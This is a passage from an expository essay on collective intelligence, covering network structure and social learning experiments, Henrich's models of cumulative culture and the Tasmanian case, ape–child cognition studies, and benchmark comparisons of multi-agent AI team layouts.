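In simulations, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, found that the better network depended on the copying rule. Inefficient networks did better when agents copied the best performer they could see, while efficient networks did better when agents copied the most common solution among their contacts. A likely reason is that a new solution starts out rare, so agents who follow the majority are slow to adopt it. Because this rule already slows convergence, an inefficient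 network isn't needed to slow it.

Which network does best also depends on the problem. In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) had people guess numbers and see their neighbours' guesses and scores. Networks made of local cliques did better on problems that needed broad exploration, while networks with more long-range links did better on problems that needed less exploration. Lazer and Friedman's simulation is consistent with the second finding, since on a problem with only one peak every network reaches the top and efficient networks get there sooner.

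Even a single project may need different networks at different stages. In *Facts and figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) varied the connections in groups of 16 who had to find information and work out what it meant. In tightly clustered networks, where a person's contacts also talk to each other, people found more diverse facts but proposed less diverse theories. Clustering may help people avoid looking up facts their contacts have already found, but it may also expose them to the same theory from several contacts.

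*Copy or collaborate?* suggests changing how people use their connections rather than the connections themselves. In its model, agents who collaborate combine their perspectives to find solutions that neither would reach alone, much like the relay teams in Hong and Page's simulation. Sparse networks did better when agents only copied, but when agents collaborated for at least one of ten rounds and copied afterwards, a fully connected network beat one arranged in a line on both the best and the average result. Delaying copying gave the group time to search, and full connection then let everyone adopt the best solution in a single round.

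### Dividing a group of six

Converging can also hurt a group when its members' partial solutions would be more useful together. Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd studied this in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016). In a computer task, groups of six combined ingredients to make increasingly effective remedies. Participants could improve the remedies along separate paths, and the most complex remedies required products from more than one path.

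Derex and Boyd compared fully connected groups of six, where each participant could learn from all five others, with partially connected groups, which they divided into two subgroups of three with limited contact between them. Members of the fully connected groups tended to copy their most successful members, so everyone soon used the same approach. The partially connected groups kept more varied solutions and produced complex remedies that no fully connected group made.

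The groups had the same number of members, so size can't explain the difference. But success in the task depended on the kind of diversity that separation preserves. If one path had led all the way to the best remedy, dividing the group might only have slowed it down. The subgroups also needed some contact, because two isolated teams could each have perfected one half of a remedy without ever combining the halves. A different number of ties may be best for helping inventions spread and survive over generations, because a population can also lose what it has discovered.

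### Scientists who stop testing too soon

Communication can also reduce the variety of approaches without any copying. Scientists who share honest data and reason correctly about it can all abandon a good theory because early experiments happened to go badly. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) gives an example in which four medical researchers must choose between an old treatment and a new one.

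Researchers A, B, C and D know how well the old treatment works, so using it teaches them nothing about the new one. Before the trials, they think the probability that the new treatment is better is 33%, 49%, 51% and 66% respectively. Everyone uses the treatment they think is better, so only C and D try the new one. It is better, but both get disappointing results. Each result has a probability of 40% if the new treatment is better and 60% if it is worse, so each multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by two thirds.

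If everyone sees both results, the four probabilities fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. Nobody uses the new treatment again, and the mistake is permanent because only using the treatment can produce new evidence. This happens 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4) even though the researchers use Bayes' rule correctly.

Suppose the four form a circle with C and D on opposite sides, so that A and B see D's results but C and D don't see each other's. D then sees only her own result, so her probability falls from 66% to 56% and she continues. If her next three experiments are favourable, each multiplying the odds by one and a half, B's probability rises to 59% and he switches to the new treatment. Because D didn't see C's result, she kept experimenting, which gave the group time to correct an error.

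Zollman simulated this kind of learning in three networks of up to about ten researchers: a circle, a circle with a central member who could communicate with everyone, and a network linking every pair. The circle settled on the better option most often, followed by the circle with a centre and then the fully connected network. He also tested every distinct pattern of connections among six people. The most accurate networks generally had few links, and the fastest had many.

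The size of this benefit depends on how hard it is to tell the options apart. In Zollman's simulations, the old option succeeded 50% of the time and the better one 50.1%. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with a wider range of values. With ten researchers making 1,000 trials each per round, the circle's advantage was less than two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time. At 52.5% and above, the paper found no difference.

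Researchers need about a million trials for the better option's average success rate to lie two standard errors above 50% if its true rate is 50.1%, but only about 1,600 if its true rate is 52.5%. One researcher can collect 1,600 trials in two rounds. At the higher rate, unlucky results are therefore much less likely to make everyone stop testing the better option, so hiding those results from colleagues has little benefit.

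Adding people also reduces the effect. Rosenstock and colleagues ran Zollman's difficult case, with the success rate at 50.1%, in groups of 100.

| | Everyone linked | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that settled on the better option | 99.12% | 100% |
| Average rounds until they settled | 20 | 1,977 |

The circle took about 99 times as long as the fully connected network, and the error it avoided occurred in fewer than 1% of the fully connected groups. The large group collects so much evidence per round that it seldom abandons the better option by mistake. In this model, a larger group therefore compensates for the risk of full connection, while a sparse network mainly helps a small group that can't recruit.

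In Rosenstock and colleagues' simulations, sparse communication often improved accuracy too little to matter, while the delay it caused remained large. They never found that it reduced accuracy. They also point out that a community can protect itself by having some scientists keep testing the less popular option, or by having everyone require more data before abandoning a theory. Those remedies seem better to me than withholding evidence, because they address the premature decision to stop testing and still let everyone use all the data.

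### When influence improves an estimate

In the earlier formulas for averages, people's estimates were fixed. If people see each other's estimates and revise their own, diversity falls. But this doesn't necessarily make the crowd's average less accurate, because the individual errors may fall by just as much.

Suppose the four people who guessed 90, 100, 110 and 120, when the truth was 100, each now move halfway towards the average of the guesses they can see.

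| What the members see | Crowd's average after one revision |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 105 |
| Everyone else's guesses | 105 |
| Everyone else's guesses, but the person who guessed 100 doesn't move | 104.2 |
| Only the guess of 90, while that person sees all the others | 100 |
| Only the guess of 120, while that person sees all the others | 110 |

When everyone sees everyone else and moves by the same fraction, the average stays at 105. Diversity falls from 125 to 14, and the members' average squared error falls from 150 to 39. The individuals become much more accurate, but the crowd's estimate does not improve. An observer might wrongly take their close agreement as a sign that the average is right.

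In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz and colleagues found that seeing other people's answers made a group's estimates less diverse without making the group more accurate. They divided 144 students into groups of 12 and asked them factual questions about Switzerland, such as its population density and crime figures. The students answered each question five times, and in some conditions they saw the others' answers or the group's average before answering again. Seeing this information also made the students more confident.

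The average can improve if accurate people revise less than inaccurate ones, as in the third row of the table. Becker, Brackbill and Centola found this in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (2017), in which online groups of 40 made numerical estimates and revised them twice. In decentralised networks, each person saw the average estimate of the same number of neighbours. These groups' averages became more accurate because people whose first estimates were good tended to change them less.

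In centralised networks, everyone saw one central person's estimate, and the result depended on it. If her estimate was on the same side of the group's average as the truth, she could pull the average towards the truth. If it was on the other side, she could make the average less accurate, as the guess of 120 does in the table.

Lorenz's students all had access to the same information and nobody was at the centre, so centralisation can't explain why their averages didn't improve. The improvement in a decentralised group may be too small to detect easily in 12 groups of 12. Becker and colleagues show that social influence doesn't have to make a crowd less accurate, but they don't show that every crowd should discuss its estimates before averaging them. If everyone has the same bias, nobody is accurate enough to pull the average towards the truth.

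### How a central member can cancel the value of numbers

We can calculate how much a central person reduces a crowd's effective number. Suppose everyone starts with an independent error of variance σ², and the final estimate gives each person a weight w, with the weights adding up to 1. Its variance is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, so

effective number = 1 / Σw².

If 40 people have equal weights, the effective number is 40. In a second group of 40, 39 people see only the central person's estimate, she sees the average of theirs, and everyone moves halfway as before. Her estimate carries half the weight in the result and the other 39 share the rest, so the effective number is 3.9. It can't exceed 4 however many people join, because the central person's error never averages out.

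Group size matters so little in this network that improving one person can matter far more. Halving the central person's typical error raises the effective number, still measured in ordinary members, from 3.9 to 14.5. The same improvement in one member of the equally weighted group raises it only from 40 to 40.8. But the equally weighted group is still more accurate, so training the central person only partly offsets the accuracy lost by giving her so much influence.

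Putting one person at the center makes more sense when that person is much more capable than everyone else. If the central person makes no errors, the same network has an effective number of 156, almost four times that of the equally weighted group. The group has to know who this person is, and she must have that advantage on the question at hand. The same conditions apply to systems of AI agents with a single coordinating agent.

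### Do abler members need more connections or fewer?

How much the pattern of connections matters depends on what the researchers are better at. In Zollman's model, a better experimenter might collect more data per round. Rosenstock and colleagues found that the circle's advantage shrinks as each researcher runs more trials, because larger samples are less often misleading. Researchers who get better evidence can therefore communicate more freely with less risk of settling on the wrong theory.

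People who are better at recognising and copying the best solution among their contacts may need fewer ties, or more time apart, because they spread good solutions faster and so everyone settles on the same one sooner. This follows from the simulations in which agents copy the best performer, but experiments have yet to vary people's ability and their network together on a rugged problem.

Willingness to explore can matter more than either skill. Kummerfeld and Zollman simulated eight agents who usually chose whichever of two options had the better past results but sometimes tried the other. Rosenstock and colleagues repeated this with agents who explored 5% of the time and with agents who explored 35%. Circles did better than fully connected networks at the lower rate but worse at the higher rate. As in the other model, the difference shrank when the better option was easier to recognise.

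Stubborn members also keep a group exploring alternatives, so isolating them can make disagreement last too long. Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, found that either limited information or extreme initial beliefs could preserve a useful division of labour. When he combined them, the diversity lasted indefinitely and the scientists failed to agree. A group of stubborn people may therefore need more contact than one whose members readily follow the evidence they see.

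## Building knowledge over generations: inventiveness against population and contact

A group that meets for an afternoon can share what its members already know. Over generations, people also add to what they pass on, building up knowledge and techniques that none of them could have invented alone. This process, called *cumulative culture*, makes individual capability hard to separate from group size, because other people worked out most of what a capable person can do.

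*Why societies vary in their rates of innovation*, a 2009 chapter by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, illustrates this with the Burke and Wills expedition. In 1860 Robert Burke and three companions left central Australia for the north coast with camels and 12 weeks of food. They reached the coast but ran out of supplies on the way back. They couldn't work out how to catch the fish in the creek they were following or trap birds and rats. They copied local Aboriginal people in making bread from nardoo, a fern, but didn't know how to process it so that it was safe to eat. Burke and Wills died, and their companion King survived because the Yantruwanta people took him in.

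The men were exhausted, so their case doesn't show what healthy people could have invented given years to try. But training, equipment and months in the desert did not replace what any local teenager had learned from older relatives.

### How far an invention spreads

In the same chapter, Henrich compares inventiveness with contact in a simple model. Everyone in a large population has the same chance e of inventing something useful. Anyone who doesn't invent it can try to learn it from k associates, and has a chance q of learning it from each associate who has it. The share of people who end up with the invention, s, then satisfies

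s = e + (1 − e) × [1 − (1 − q × s)^k].

Each associate has the invention with probability s, so the chance of learning it from any one associate is q × s, and the chance of failing with all k of them is (1 − q × s)^k. The unknown s appears on both sides of the equation because the associates also learn from other people.

For e = 10%, q = 20% and k = 2, the equation becomes 0.036s² + 0.64s − 0.1 = 0, so s = 15.5%. Henrich gives 12% for this case, which is the answer for one associate (k = 1). The error doesn't affect his argument. The table keeps q at 20% and shows the share of people who end up with the invention.

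| Associates (k) | e = 0.1% | e = 1% | e = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 1.7% | 15.5% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 4.6% | 29.3% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 14.9% | 41.9% |
| 7 | 57.6% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| 10 | 84.2% | 84.4% | 86.5% |
| 12 | 91.0% | 91.2% | 92.2% |

When people have two associates, being a hundred times more inventive makes them about 93 times as likely to end up with the invention. When they have 12 associates, the same difference in inventiveness raises their chance of ending up with it by about one percentage point.

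The change happens around k × q = 1, which in this table means five associates. While few people have the invention, the chance of learning it from somebody is about k × q × s. The equation is then roughly s = e + k × q × s, so

s ≈ e / (1 − k × q).

We can get the same result by following the invention from person to person. Each inventor passes it to k × q others on average, each of them passes it to k × q more, and so on. If k × q is 0.8, five people eventually have the invention for every inventor, counting the inventor, so doubling the number of inventors doubles the number of people who have it. If k × q is above 1, each round of learning is bigger than the last, as in an epidemic, and the spread slows only when most of the people it reaches already have the invention. The number of people who invented it independently then makes little difference to how many end up with it.

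Henrich imagines an observer who visits two equally inventive populations (e = 0.1%), one with four associates per person and the other with 12. Almost nobody in the first population has the invention, while nine tenths of the second do. The observer might conclude that the second population is cleverer, although its members only have more people to learn from.

### Geniuses and Butterflies

Henrich later illustrated this in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) with two imaginary populations, the Geniuses and the Butterflies. A Genius makes a certain invention once in ten lifetimes and a Butterfly once in a thousand, but a Genius has one friend to learn from and a Butterfly has ten. In both populations, someone whose friend has the invention learns it half the time.

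In the equation, the Geniuses have e = 10%, k = 1 and q = 50%, which gives 18.2%. The Butterflies have e = 0.1% and k = 10, with the same q, which gives 99.9%. The difference comes from the number of friends, k, as changing k alone shows.

| Friends | Geniuses with the invention | Butterflies with the invention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.2% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 48.0% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 81.1% | 76.4% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

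The threshold is two friends. A third friend raises the Butterflies from 6% to 76%, nearly level with equally sociable Geniuses, and seven more add little. So the tenfold advantage in friends that Henrich gave the Butterflies is much larger than they needed, and a smaller advantage below the threshold would have helped them little. Collins (2016), reviewing the book in *Henrich’s The Secret of Our Success*, rightly adds that the sociable group does better only within certain parameters.

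The example also leaves out the number of Geniuses and Butterflies, which can reverse the result. Suppose there are a thousand possible inventions of this kind. In an isolated group of 100 Butterflies, the chance that anyone makes a given invention is 9.5%. If someone does, nearly everyone learns it, so the average Butterfly ends up with about 95 inventions. A group of 100 Geniuses makes nearly all thousand, and although each invention spreads poorly, the average Genius ends up with 182. A group of Butterflies needs about 200 members to match that average and about 3,000 to reach 950.

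Contact can therefore make up for low inventiveness only if the population is large enough for somebody to make the invention. Henrich states this condition, but it is easy to miss because N doesn't appear in his equation. For 12 associates and q = 20%, the equation still has a solution near 91% when e is zero, even though there would then be no invention for people to learn.

It's also easy to confuse k, the number of associates a person has, with N, the size of the population. Someone who moves from a village to a city of a million people but still talks to only a dozen people has the same k. A larger population makes more inventions, but they reach each person only through the people that person meets.

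Individual ability also matters in the model through q, which depends on how well people learn, how hard the invention is to learn, and how willing others are to share it. With six associates and e = 10%, raising q from 10% to 20% increases the share of people who have the invention from 20% to 56%, and raising q to 30% increases it to 84%. If a general rise in intelligence made people better at learning as well as at inventing, it could push a population over the threshold without anyone gaining more associates.

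In *What Makes Us Smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) treat larger populations as generally better, but they think there is a best level of contact, because fully connected groups can settle on one approach too soon, as in Derex and Boyd's remedy experiment.

### How a small population can lose a skill

So far we have assumed that an invention stays in the population once somebody makes it. But people copy imperfectly, so a skill can get worse each time somebody learns it. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) modelled how a population's size affects whether a skill improves or decays.

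In Henrich's model, N learners in each generation try to copy the most skilled person. The most common result is a skill that falls short of the original by α. Results vary around this with a spread β, so a few learners do better than the person they copied, through luck or a successful experiment. The results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail of high values.

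The average of a Gumbel distribution lies 0.577β above its most common value, and the expected best of N independent draws lies a further β × ln N above that. The best learner in the new generation therefore differs from the best person in the old one by an average of

−α + β × (0.577 + ln N).

Henrich derives the same expression for the change in the population's average skill. The first term is the loss from copying, and the second is the gain from having many learners and choosing the best of them as the next generation's model. The skill improves if N is greater than

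N* = e^(α/β − 0.577),

where e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718.

| Typical loss divided by spread (α/β) | Learners needed to keep the skill from decaying |
|---|---|
| 5 | 83 |
| 6 | 227 |
| 7 | 616 |
| 8 | 1,670 |
| 9 | 4,550 |

If better learners reduced the typical loss from 8β to 7β, the benefit would be the same as multiplying the population by 2.7. Doubling the population adds only 0.69β per generation, whether it grows from a hundred to two hundred or from one million to two million. As in parallel search, each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the population by the same factor again.

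But better copying doesn't always lower the threshold. If everyone became more careful, so that α and β both halved, their ratio would stay the same and the population would need just as many learners. Skills would decay or improve half as fast. Progress in this model depends on mistakes in copying, a few of which turn out to be improvements.

A population that shrinks can lose its complex skills while keeping its simple ones. If the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 800, a skill with α/β = 7 keeps improving, though more slowly, while one with α/β = 8 begins to decay.

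### Tasmania

Henrich built this model to explain the history of Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas flooded the land they had crossed and left a strait 200 kilometres wide. When Europeans arrived, about 4,000 people lived on the island. Henrich excludes children and the elderly, then halves the number of remaining adults because men and women did different work, which leaves about 800 potential learners for any one skill.

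The Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal people across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and nets. The archaeological record suggests that some of this gap came from loss. At the Rocky Cape site, stone tools outnumbered bone tools by three to one 7,000 years ago and by 15 to one about 4,000 years ago, and soon afterwards bone tools disappeared. Fish bones, which had been common, disappeared about 3,800 years ago. Meanwhile, stone tools became somewhat finer. This fits a model in which simple skills can improve while complex ones decay.

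Henrich compares Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, which is colder, to consider whether a cold climate might have made these tools less useful. Foragers in Tierra del Fuego hunted seals and birds, as the Tasmanians did, but they also fished with nets, sewed clothes and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven tools. Their population was at least twice as large as Tasmania's.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, argue that the bone point is the only kind of Tasmanian artefact known to have been lost. People made bone points by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians continued to weave baskets and build bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are harder to make, and to learn songs and dances that are harder to copy. If a shrinking population loses its most difficult skills first,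 Tasmanians should have lost these skills before they lost bone points.

Henrich thought people had used some of the bone tools to make warm clothing, so losing the tools may have meant losing a more complex craft. That is possible, but archaeologists can only infer the loss of the craft from the visible loss of the tools. The evidence from fishing is also uncertain. Henrich mentions a suggestion that the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals, although he points out that seal bones still appear after the fish bones stop.

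Even if the Tasmanians did lose complex skills, we can't tell from one island how much population mattered. When the sea rose, they lost land, population and contact with the mainland at once, and the climate also changed. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied to Vaesen in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. They left Tasmania for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depends on it.

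### Do people copy the best?

Vaesen and colleagues also object that real learners seldom copy the most skilled person in the population. In many small-scale societies, children learn mainly from their parents. In Vaesen's simulations (*Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, 2012), population size had no effect on skill when learners copied whatever was most common. When they copied people at random, it affected skill only within a certain range.

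Henrich had already considered learners who copy the best person only a fraction of the time and otherwise copy their parents. In his formula, this slows the change in skill but does not change the threshold N*. The formula optimistically assumes that copying a parent causes no average loss of skill. Even if it does, the people who copy the best performer can maintain that person's skill by themselves if there are at least N* of them. Population size therefore still matters, though the population may have to be up to ten times larger if only one learner in ten copies the best.

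Henrich and colleagues cite field studies in which people first learn a craft from their parents and later update their skills by learning from someone better. Among the Aka of central Africa, for example, boys learn from great elephant hunters. In a larger population, people are more likely to have a better teacher within reach. This evidence suggests that purely parental learning probably does not describe most societies, so the objection weakens the model but does not refute it.

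As in parallel search, the benefit of adding learners depends on how their results are distributed. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 learners raises the expected best result by 1.8 standard deviations in a Gumbel distribution, but by only 0.6 in a normal one. Henrich and colleagues report one relevant measurement, by Bell, who found that the skills of women learning a weaving technique in Tonga followed a Gumbel distribution. This is not much evidence for a general law, since it covers only one craft in one group of islands.

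A loss of skill also doesn't always reduce complexity. Vaesen and colleagues point out that people who get worse at fishing with nets may practise more, or accept a smaller catch, instead of giving up nets. Henrich and colleagues reply that some losses destroy a whole technology, as when people can no longer make bowstrings and their bows become useless. Both can happen, so the effect of lost skill on the number of tools depends on how the tools work. In simulations by Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (*Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, 2014), population size mattered much less when complexity meant that the parts of a technology depended on each other.

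### Comparing toolkits across societies

Comparing many populations is a better test than studying one island. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared ten island societies, using records of the tools people used to get food from the sea around the time of early European contact. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Across all ten societies, a population ten times larger had nearly twice as many kinds of tool.

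If this relationship were causal, a larger population would expand the toolkit, but at a steeply falling rate. Growing from 1,000 people to 10,000 would expand it by the same percentage as growing from 10,000 to 100,000. Islands suit this kind of test because the sea limits whom people can learn from, which makes it easier to tell where a population ends.

*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found a similar association in 40 groups of farmers and herders. But Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that had compared population size with at least one other possible cause, and only these two supported population size. In four of the others, toolkits were related only to environmental risk, the danger that food will run out. *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) adds that surveys of hunter-gatherers have found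 that risk predicts toolkit complexity better than population density does.

Henrich and colleagues reply that these studies used the wrong population. The theory concerns the number of people who learn from one another, which they call the effective population, while a census counts everyone in a language group or territory. If hunters learn from neighbouring groups, a group of 300 may draw on the knowledge of thousands. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* (2022) shows that the effective population can also be far smaller than the census count when many people learn from one teacher, much as a central person reduced the effective number of a crowd.

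The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a critic can't easily rule out contact that nobody measured. The six negative results are therefore weak evidence against the theory, and for the same reason there is rather little field evidence for it.

The positive results have problems too. Larger societies have more specialists, who can learn difficult crafts because they don't have to learn everything else. Vaesen and colleagues note that neither study controlled for this. Better tools may also feed more people, in which case the toolkit would affect population size instead of the other way round.

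Henrich and Muthukrishna describe work by Winkler and colleagues on US patents from 1880 to 1940, which found that counties with more people produced more patents per person, not just more in total. This suggests that the same person would invent more in a bigger place, although inventive people may simply have moved to busy counties. To address this, Winkler and colleagues looked at immigration driven by factors such as famines abroad and the routes of new railways. This helps, but railways also bring trade and investment, which could themselves encourage invention.

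### Experiments with larger and smaller groups

Laboratory experiments can change the size of a group while keeping everything else the same. Maxime Derex and colleagues did this in *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity* (2013). They put men in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 to play a computer game in which each player could make either simple arrowheads or fishing nets. The nets were harder to make but earned more. Everyone first saw how to make both. On each turn, players could see the scores of the other members of their group and look at how one of them had made a tool.

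Larger groups were more likely to improve their tools and to keep making both nets and arrowheads. Small groups more often lost the ability to make a good net and relied on arrowheads instead. This matches Henrich's model, in which groups lose the complex skill first.

Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014), in *Sociality influences cultural complexity*, varied the number of people each learner could learn from. In one experiment, participants recreated a picture with image-editing software, then passed on what they had learned to the next "generation". Performance improved over ten generations when each participant could learn from five people, but not when they could learn from only one. In a second experiment, the first generation learned from experts how to tie difficult knots. Skill then declined in both conditions, but faster when each learner had only one teacher. By the last generation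 of each experiment, everyone with five teachers was more skilled than everyone with one.

Random assignment makes these results better evidence of cause and effect than any comparison of islands. But the second study is closer to a test of k than of N, because it varied how many people each learner could see. Both studies also made it easy to find the best person to copy, which is harder in real life because learners don't see a score for each person's skill.

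In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) took this help away. They had 543 students make paper planes over several generations. Depending on the condition, each student had to look at one, two or four planes from the previous generation. Students had the same time to look at each plane, so those who saw four had four times as long as those who saw one. In a further condition, each person worked alone and made eight planes in a row.

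| Condition | Change in flight distance from first to eighth generation |
|---|---|
| Working alone | +1.38 m |
| One earlier plane | +1.21 m |
| Two earlier planes | +0.22 m |
| Four earlier planes | −0.23 m |

The larger groups had more varied planes and a better top plane to copy in the first generation, but they made no clear progress. Students still tended to copy the planes that flew furthest, but they copied less accurately when they had seen more planes. Fay and colleagues suggest that people can't keep the design, construction and performance of several planes in mind at once. This explanation is plausible but tentative, because larger groups also made planes with more folds, which may have been harder to copy.

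An earlier paper plane experiment by Caldwell and Millen also found no benefit from seeing up to three planes instead of one. Everyone had the same total time, so students who saw more planes had less time for each. Fay's result shows that this time limit doesn't fully explain the lack of benefit.

The experiments are compatible if extra people help only when learners can ignore most of them. Henrich's formula assumes that learners can find the best person without effort, however large N becomes. When they have to examine everyone, the search uses up attention they need for learning, a coordination problem like those that limit teams. *A cultural evolutionary theory that explains both gradual and punctuated change* (2022) similarly argues that cities may offer so many similar options that learners can no longer tell which are best. Rankings, apprenticeships and reputations may therefore determine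 how much a society gains from its size.

### How much one person can learn

As knowledge accumulates, it takes longer to learn. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (Mesoudi, 2011) presents models in which each generation has to learn more than the last before it can add anything. In these models, progress eventually stops because people spend all their time learning what others already know.

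Adding people may not raise this limit. In the model from *Cultural evolution by capital accumulation* (2020), a population's knowledge levels off at an amount that depends on how much time people have, how efficiently they learn, and how much they gain from investing in new ideas, but not on population size. Where such a limit applies, more capable learners can still raise it.

Humans seem to have been well below this limit for most of their history. Collins notes that people in small-scale societies may use 3,000 to 5,000 words, while a typical American 17-year-old knows 40,000 to 60,000. He asks why people had so much spare capacity if natural selection fitted their brains to the culture of the time. The question has no settled answer, but the figures suggest that our ancestors' culture could grow much larger before individual memory became the main obstacle.

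Specialisation is a way around the limit, since no one has to learn everything, but it means fewer people know each part. *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* (2023) models this trade-off and finds that dividing a population into guilds may give it more tools but also make it more likely to lose some of them.

By Henrich's threshold, a population of 5,000 learners can maintain a skill with α/β = 9 if everyone practises it. If they split into ten guilds of 500, each guild can maintain only skills with α/β below about 6.8. Specialists practise more, so their copying losses should be smaller, but specialisation makes sense only if this makes up for having fewer people practise each craft.

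### Apes and toddlers

If culture provides most of what people can do, it is useful to know how able humans are before they acquire much of it. To investigate this, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half (*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, 2007).

Some tests concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, choosing the larger of two amounts, or using a stick to reach something. The children and the chimpanzees both succeeded on these about 68% of the time, and the orangutans 59%. The other tests were social, such as copying a solution someone had just demonstrated or using a pointing gesture to find a reward. The children succeeded on about 74% of these and the apes on about 35%.

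The results suggest that humans start out with a special advantage in learning from others, not a general advantage. In Henrich's model, this means young children have a much higher q. This would also explain why enlarging a troop of chimpanzees doesn't bring it closer to developing algebra. If a chimpanzee had a 1% chance of learning a technique from each associate who knew it, it would need more than a hundred such associates before the technique could spread widely. The ability to learn from others, which makes large groups useful, is therefore an individual capability.

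Frans de Waal and colleagues objected in 2008 that the conditions favoured the children. Humans gave all the tests, so the children watched and copied their own species while the apes had to learn from another. The children also sat close to a parent, and the apes were behind a barrier. Herrmann and colleagues replied that the same people had given the physical tests, on which the chimpanzees did as well as the children. That answers the worry that the apes were generally uneasy or distracted, but not the worry about the social tests, because reading a human gesture is easier for someone who has grown up among humans.

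Later work supports this part of the objection. Jamie Russell and colleagues (2011) used social and physical tests to compare apes raised by people in an environment rich in communication with apes from ordinary zoos and laboratories. The apes raised by people did better, especially on communication, and their results were close to those of the two-and-a-half-year-olds. Few apes have had such an upbringing, so the comparison is small, but it suggests that part of the gap Herrmann found came from experience.

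The children had also been exposed to culture, since at two and a half they could already talk and adults had been teaching them every day. But their brains had years of growth ahead, while some of the chimpanzees were adults. A draw on the physical tests therefore doesn't show that adult humans would have no advantage without culture.

Victoria Wobber, Herrmann and colleagues (2014) followed up by comparing children aged two to four with young chimpanzees and bonobos. The two-year-olds did about as well as the apes on physical tests, but by four the children were ahead, while the apes had hardly improved. The children's lead on social tests had also grown. Human brains mature quickly between those ages, and children learn thousands of words and how to count, so the comparison can't separate the effects of maturation from those of teaching.

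## Machine collectives: better models against more agents

AI agents are far easier to experiment on than people, since nobody can raise the same child twice, once with teaching and once without. A researcher can start any number of copies of one model with the same knowledge and instructions, then swap in a better model while keeping the number of agents and their connections the same. Enough of these runs would fill in the table that Lewontin wanted, with an outcome for every combination of causes.

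A model that does better on tests may be better or worse at working with others, so switching models can change more than individual capability. Adding agents also usually adds computing power, which researchers often measure in *tokens*, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. Researchers can divide a fixed number of tokens among the agents or give each agent its own full amount. Three agents sharing 4,800 tokens equally have 1,600 each and use some of them for messages, whereas giving each agent 4,800 triples the total to 14,400. Many results that seem to conflict come from experiments that allocated tokens differently.

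### Four ways to arrange a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four common layouts:

- In an *independent* team, the agents work alone and a final step joins their results.
- In a *centralized* team, one agent, the orchestrator, divides up the task, hands out the parts and checks what comes back.
- In a *decentralized* team, every agent can exchange messages with every other, and they debate until they settle on an answer.
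- A *hybrid* team has an orchestrator, but the other agents can also exchange some messages directly.

Most of the teams had three working agents, plus an orchestrator if the layout used one. In the independent layout, the final step pasted the agents' results together without comparing them or taking a vote. These teams had no way to recognise a right answer, so their poor results aren't evidence against voting or parallel search.

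### Splitting one budget

Kim and colleagues, who work mainly at Google and MIT, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). They ran each model alone and in each of the four layouts, with the same tools and instructions. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 configurations.

| Benchmark | One agent's success rate | Change with the worst layout | Change with the best layout |
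|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (analysts' questions) | 34.9% | +57% (independent) | +80.8% (centralized) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% (independent) | +9.2% (decentralized) |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% (independent) | +5.6% (decentralized) |
| Terminal-Bench (typed computer commands) | 34.4% | −19.2% (centralized) | +1.7% (independent) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | −14.9% (independent) | −2.1% (hybrid) |
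| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% (independent) | −39.1% (hybrid) |

The changes are relative to one agent, so +80.8% means that success on the finance questions rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. The mean change across all benchmarks and layouts was −0.3%, but this depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks and would be roughly −15% without the finance questions.

Records of the agents' work help explain the difference. To answer a finance question, one agent can read regulatory news while a second reads company filings and a third looks at the effect on operations. In PlanCraft, a single agent looks up a recipe, moves the ingredients and makes the item. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to make the item, although only the third job was necessary. The same models gained on one kind of task and lost on the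 other, which is good support for Bostrom's view that collectives do well on problems that can be broken into parts.

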